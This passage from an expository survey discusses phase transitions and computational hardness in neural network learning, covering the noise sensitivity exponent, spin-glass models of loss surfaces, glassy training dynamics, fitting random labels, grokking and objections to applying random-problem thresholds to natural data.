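The milder kind of hardness depends on keeping f fixed as d grows. Song and colleagues studied the function cos(2πγz), with a frequency γ of at least 2√d. For d = 1,000, it completes a cycle each time z changes by about 0.016 or less. They proved that if the labels contain even a small amount of noise, an efficient learning algorithm would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. If that assumption is right, no polynomial amount of data makes the function easy to learn from noisy labels. Without noise, the LLL algorithm learns it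 from d + 1 examples, even though gradient methods and statistical query algorithms fail.

### When the signal is weak

Functions with a generative exponent above 2 may be rare in practice. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) points out that such functions, apart from parities and similar rules, usually depend on exact cancellations like the one in z²e^(−z²). A small change to the function destroys the cancellation. Functions without symmetry typically have exponent 1 and even functions typically have exponent 2, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough for both.

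The constant in front of d can still be very large when the labels are noisy. Defilippis and colleagues consider labels of the form √λ f(z) + ξ, where f is even, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β\* as the smallest whole number β for which f(z)^β correlates with z² − 1. As λ becomes small, about 1/λ examples per dimension contain enough information to start recovering w\*, but message passing needs about λ^(−β\*) examples per dimension.

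The growth of the overlap in phase retrieval helps explain this result. There, each round of message passing multiplied the overlap by √(2α), where the 2 is the variance of z², which the noiseless label determines completely. For other even functions, the 2 becomes V, the variance of the average of z² given the label, and message passing starts to work when αV exceeds 1. With weak labels, the information about z² comes from powers of √λ f(z). The first power that correlates with z² − 1 has an effect of size λ^(β\*/2), so V is of order λ^(β\*).

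For f(z) = z², β\* is 1, and the amount of data needed for message passing grows as the same power of 1/λ as the information limit. For f(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, β\* is 2 because f is uncorrelated with z² − 1 but f² is correlated with it. Making a weak signal ten times weaker then raises the information limit about tenfold and the amount of data needed for message passing about a hundredfold. Defilippis and colleagues found that β\* is at most 2 for every polynomial of degree below 20, though they constructed functions for which it is 3 and 4.

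The same exponent, β\*, affects how much data message passing needs for specialisation in wide committee machines, because the teacher's other hidden units act like noise while the student is learning one of them. With p hidden units, specialisation is possible in principle with about p examples per input dimension, or about one per weight. For even activation functions, message passing needs about p^(β\*) examples per input dimension. With 100 hidden units and β\* = 2, that is about 100 examples per weight.

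ReLU has β\* = 1, so the theory predicts no growing gap for it. Yet ReLU students often took extremely long to specialise in the experiments by Barbier and colleagues. Those experiments used networks with a width proportional to the number of inputs, while Defilippis and colleagues let the number of inputs go to infinity first. Very wide networks may therefore have a source of difficulty that the noise sensitivity exponent does not capture.

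## Deep networks trained on natural data

Theorists can calculate the density above which no solution exists when the labels are random, and the density at which recovery becomes possible when the teacher is known. They cannot calculate either for a network trained on photographs or text, because nobody knows the distribution that produces such data. Evidence for phases in the networks people use comes from simplified models of the loss and from experiments on how training behaves.

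### Loss surfaces as spin glasses

By 2014, researchers had noticed that large networks gave very similar results from one training run to the next, although their loss had many local minima. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, explained this by modeling the loss as the energy of a spin glass.

They wrote the network's output as a sum over paths, each running from one input through one unit per layer to the output. With ReLU units, a path is inactive and contributes nothing if any unit on it outputs zero. An active path contributes its input multiplied by every weight along it. For example, an active path with an input of 2 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 3 contributes −3.

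A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has 250,000 paths but only 7,550 weights. To make the sum tractable, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that:

- each path has its own independent Gaussian input, although in this example 2,500 paths share each input
- all paths are equally likely to be active, whatever the inputs are
- a small set of distinct weights can replace the full set, and these are spread evenly over the paths
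- the squares of the weights add up to a fixed total

The loss then becomes, up to constants,

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H},$$

where H is the number of layers of weights, the X are independent standard Gaussian numbers and Λ is the number of distinct weights. Λ equals the H-th root of the number of paths, so in this example the spin glass has only 63 variables.

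Mathematicians had already counted the minima of this function. For large Λ, almost all of them lie in a narrow band above the global minimum. For H = 3, the band runs from the global minimum, about −1.657 per variable, to −1.633, so even a search that stops at the top of the band comes within 1.5% of the lowest value. Above the band, every flat point is a saddle with many downhill directions. Reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long, but Choromanska and colleagues argued that this doesn't matter in practice, because the global minimum often overfits. They also trained networks with 25 to 500 hidden units on shrunken images of digits. In larger networks, the test loss varied less between runs, and its correlation with the training loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500.

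In this model, finding the exact minimum is hard, but finding one nearly as good is easy. The formula does not contain the number of training examples, so the model cannot have an easy phase that becomes hard as data accumulate. The formula does not contain the labels either, so the landscape is the same for true and random labels.

Choromanska and colleagues called some of their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic". A year later, in *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous asked whether theorists could do without some of them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the calculation beyond ReLU units in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), but still described the original link to spin glasses as dependent on very strong assumptions. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent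 researchers no longer try to derive spin glasses from networks, but use spin glasses as a tractable setting for studying gradient descent, as in the spiked matrix-tensor model.

### Does training slow down like a glass?

When a spin glass cools suddenly, its energy falls more and more slowly and levels off above the minimum. The glass also ages, meaning that the longer ago it cooled, the longer it takes to move a given distance. In *Comparing Dynamics* (2018), Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues looked for ageing in neural networks by measuring how far the weights move in a time t after a waiting time $t_w$:

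$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[w_i(t_w+t)-w_i(t_w)\right]^2 .$$

If the network has settled, this distance depends only on t. If the network is ageing, it also depends on $t_w$.

In one study, researchers trained four kinds of network on standard image datasets, including a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights and a ResNet with about 20 million. The loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of time while the weights aged. Once the loss was close to zero, the ageing stopped and noise in the gradients made the weights drift at random.

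A spin glass of this size would take exponentially long to reach its lowest energy, so the networks were probably not crossing high barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training slows down because the landscape becomes flat in more and more directions. Even their simplest network aged, although it had a single hidden layer of 10,000 units and resembled a model that provably has no barriers when it is wide enough.

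They then reduced this hidden layer to ten units, which left about 31,000 weights to fit 50,000 images. The loss levelled off above zero, and the weights moved much like the variables of a glass and showed signs of being trapped in bad minima. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conjectured that networks with surplus weights have an easy phase and networks with too few have a hard phase, and compared these with the phases of constraint problems. They left open whether the small network could have learned with much more time. If no setting of its weights fits the images, the network is in the impossible phase, not the hard one. Comparing a very wide network with a very narrow one also cannot show how sharp the change is.

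In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) examined the change more closely, using about ten thousand networks. For their main experiments, they compressed 60,000 images of digits to ten numbers each and trained networks with six hidden layers to separate even digits from odd ones. At about 0.18 weights per image, the final loss dropped from around 10^−2 to around 10^−10. In the jamming experiments on random data, networks needed about twice as many weights per example. Structured labels may explain part of this difference, although the networks and inputs also differed.

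Kerr Winter and Janssen next added random noise, whose strength is set by a temperature, to the training steps to see whether the networks behaved like a glass. Networks too small to fit the data aged at low temperatures. But the time the weights took to move a given distance did not diverge at any temperature above zero, and the weights showed no caging, a stage in which particles in a glass rattle in a small space before escaping. Networks large enough to fit the data did not age at all. This is compatible with the ageing that Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw in large networks, because that ageing occurred while the loss was still falling. Kerr Winter and Janssen took their measurements at the flat bottom of the loss landscape.

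The experiments showed no unambiguous glass phase. They support a fitting threshold on natural data but provide little evidence that networks below it are in a hard phase. The threshold disappears under weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, because the penalty keeps the total loss above zero.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested standard image networks in the storage setting. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, which fall into ten categories, with random ones. They then ran stochastic gradient descent with the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

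| Network | Weights (millions) | Random labels, training | Random labels, test | True labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 100 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 99.8 | 9.9 | 76.1 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 100 | 10.5 | 52.4 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 | 99.3 | 10.6 | 50.5 |

Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, without any tuning for random labels. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began to converge sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because random images differ more from one another.

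Fitting random labels was therefore easy at these sizes, but the networks were far below capacity. A random choice among ten categories contains about 3.3 bits, so the Inception network stored about 0.1 bits per weight. The best heuristics for the binary perceptron store about 0.75 bits per weight, and the networks in the jamming experiments stored about 2.8 before training failed. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network that can fit any labels on M examples with d inputs using 2M + d weights, or roughly 100,000 for CIFAR-10. Solutions exist in some much smaller networks, but the experiment did not test whether gradient descent would find them.

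Density alone does not determine whether training succeeds. AlexNet with weight decay fitted the true labels of CIFAR-10 perfectly but did not converge on random labels, even though the network, the images and the weight decay were the same.

The experiment also shows that storage can be in an easy phase for a network when learning is impossible. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) further concludes that the simplicity of the model class cannot explain why networks generalise, because the same networks that predict well when trained on true labels can also fit random ones.

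Fitting random labels to photographs is only partly a random problem, because the photographs have structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then retrained on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, so training on meaningless labels can still adapt the weights usefully to the images. The first stage could also hurt the second, because the later layers had become too specialised.

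### Sudden gains and failures to learn

Transformers sometimes improve abruptly after a long plateau, which looks like a phase transition. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo a prime number, showing them only some of the possible pairs of numbers. The networks soon memorised these pairs but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, their accuracy on the rest rose almost to 100%, an effect Power and colleagues called grokking. In the same year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that language models quickly develop a mechanism during training that looks up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The models become much better at using earlier text at the same time.

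Grokking, like the sudden drop in error on parities, is a transition in training time. It also depends on the number of examples, as the phases of a recovery problem do, and takes longer when the network sees fewer pairs. A threshold account would have to predict the share of pairs below which grokking never happens, and the change from success to failure should become sharper as the prime modulus grows.

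Training settings can also cause a failure to learn. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (Park, Lucini and Aarts, 2025) maps such failures in a network with two hidden layers of tanh units, which is far simpler than a transformer. The study varied the size of the initial weights and the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size, which acts as a temperature because it controls the noise in the gradients. The network learned well in one region of these settings, but large initial weights prevented learning in a second region and gradient noise prevented it in a third.

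Large initial weights hinder training because tanh is almost flat for large inputs. If a unit's input has a standard deviation of 3, it lies beyond ±2 about half the time, where the slope of tanh is below 0.08 and little gradient passes through. Park and colleagues calculated that the units' outputs start to cluster near −1 and +1 once the variance of the inputs exceeds 1/2. They call the region of large initial weights a jamming phase, but it is unrelated to the number of examples per weight. Restarting with smaller weights can fix the problem, so such a failure is not evidence that the task itself is hard.

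### Searching for short programs

Density also does not explain why, in grokking, a network eventually finds a general method. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 113, and a network trained on 30% of them can fit those pairs with a lookup table.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights of a trained transformer in 2023. The network represents each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding their angles. It then scores each possible answer c by summing terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for a few frequencies k. All the terms reach their maximum when c is the correct sum. In this case, researchers know that weight decay favours the general method over the lookup table.

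Larger networks can contain similar structure. In an image network, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how a detector for dog heads combines earlier detectors for eyes, snouts and fur. Such examples have led many researchers to suspect that deep learning works by searching for short programs that explain the data, but clean examples are still rare.

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal form of this search in the 1960s. It considers every program that reproduces the data and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. No computer can carry it out exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs eventually produce an answer. Versions with a time limit are computable, but the time they take grows exponentially with program length, since there are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits.

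This intractability applies to searching over all programs, just as NP-completeness applies to the hardest formulas. An efficient search for the programs that matter in practice may still be possible, but that does not explain how gradient descent, which only follows the local slope, would find them.

One proposed answer is that gradual paths connect these programs. The squared loss is a convex function of the network's outputs, so it would fall all the way if the outputs moved in a straight line from their current values to the correct ones. The weights may not be able to produce this movement. But if programs that share parts have similar weights, and simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones, gradient descent could build a program piece by piece.

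Staircase targets fit this proposal well, because each term adds one variable to what the network has already learned. The binary perceptron is a looser parallel, because algorithms find solutions in its rare dense regions but miss the far more numerous isolated ones. In both cases, success depends on which solutions an algorithm can reach, not just on whether any exist.

Large parities show that a function's having a short program is also not enough for gradient descent to learn it. A list of 100 yes-or-no entries specifies any parity of 50 bits out of 100, but the gradient toward it is too small for ordinary training to detect. This happens even though the squared loss is as convex in the network's outputs for a parity as for a staircase. The proposal therefore needs a way to tell in advance which programs gradient descent can find.

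Leap complexity provides this for some simple targets, but there is no general version. It is also unclear what counts as a program in a network with continuous weights. If the weights change smoothly from a lookup table to the angle method, no particular point marks the switch from one program to the other. The phase picture has precise definitions and numerical predictions, but only for data from a known distribution.

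### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that theory can make progress without first describing natural data in full. They see a "learning mechanics" emerging that would predict coarse statistics of training, as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They mean "mechanics" literally, since training moves the weights through their space as forces move an object.

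Some of their evidence comes from models that theorists can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks and functions of a few hidden directions. These models would play the role that the hydrogen atom plays in physics. Other evidence comes from large networks, where simple formulas describe how the loss falls with scale, and where networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations.

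The phase picture also concerns typical behaviour, and several of its models are solvable. But Simon and colleagues want a theory based on the equations of training, whereas a satisfiability threshold only describes which solutions exist. Stability arguments and the analysis of gradient flow are closer to their programme because they concern what algorithms do.

Simon and colleagues also expect learning mechanics to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple theory of realistic networks. Much of the best evidence for hard phases comes from handcrafted problems, such as large parities and functions whose coefficients cancel exactly. Even if learning mechanics succeeds, we might therefore learn little about hard phases from it, either because they are rare in practice or because the theory doesn't cover them.

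### Objections to carrying the picture over

Natural data are far from random. Photographs of dogs resemble each other, and their labels follow from what they show, so learning from one photograph helps a network classify many others. Random constraints lack this redundancy, so the thresholds found for random problems may not apply to networks trained on natural data.

Phases can also occur when the data have structure, as natural data do. Teacher networks and random features both add structure, which moves the thresholds but does not remove them. Kerr Winter and Janssen also found a fitting threshold on real images of digits. But its position depends on the data, so the number of examples per weight is not enough to predict where fitting will fail on a new task. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple description of natural data, and the lack of one is the most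 serious gap in the analogy.

Deep networks also have no single large-size limit. In satisfiability, N and M go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, but a network has a width, depth, input dimension, number of examples and training time, and the order in which these grow can change the result. This may be why theory and experiment seem to disagree about how hard wide ReLU teachers are to learn.

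One reply is that physics also uses different limits for different situations, and that a limit is useful if its predictions hold at finite size. Experimenters can check this by increasing all the relevant quantities together and seeing whether the change from success to failure becomes sharper. The check can mislead, because some changes appear only at very large sizes, as with gradient flow in phase retrieval.

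Another objection is that people keep the networks that train well and discard the rest. Gabrié and colleagues compare current networks to complex, highly evolved natural systems. People have selected features such as the size of the initial weights, the type of unit and the learning rate in this way. The ease of training today's networks may therefore reflect decades of trial and error more than any general property of learning.

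Engineers choose networks that train well, so they would avoid hard phases if these existed. Everyday success therefore gives almost no information about how large those phases are. Experiments have to go outside the range engineers normally choose, for example by narrowing a network until training fails, and then determine whether a solution still exists. The second step is rarely possible on natural data. One way around this is to train a large network first and use it as the teacher for a student of the same size, which guarantees that a solution exists for the student.

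Finally, practitioners want a low loss on new data. They rarely need to fit every training label or find a particular set of weights. Exact solutions can be much harder to find than good approximations, as in the spin-glass model of the loss and the binary perceptron.

But approximation can also be hard, as it is when searching for large sets of unlinked nodes in sparse random graphs. In the experiments with wide teacher networks, a practitioner who did not know the optimal student's error might have mistaken Adam's long plateau for the end of learning. The same uncertainty applies to language models, because nobody can calculate the lowest possible loss on natural text.
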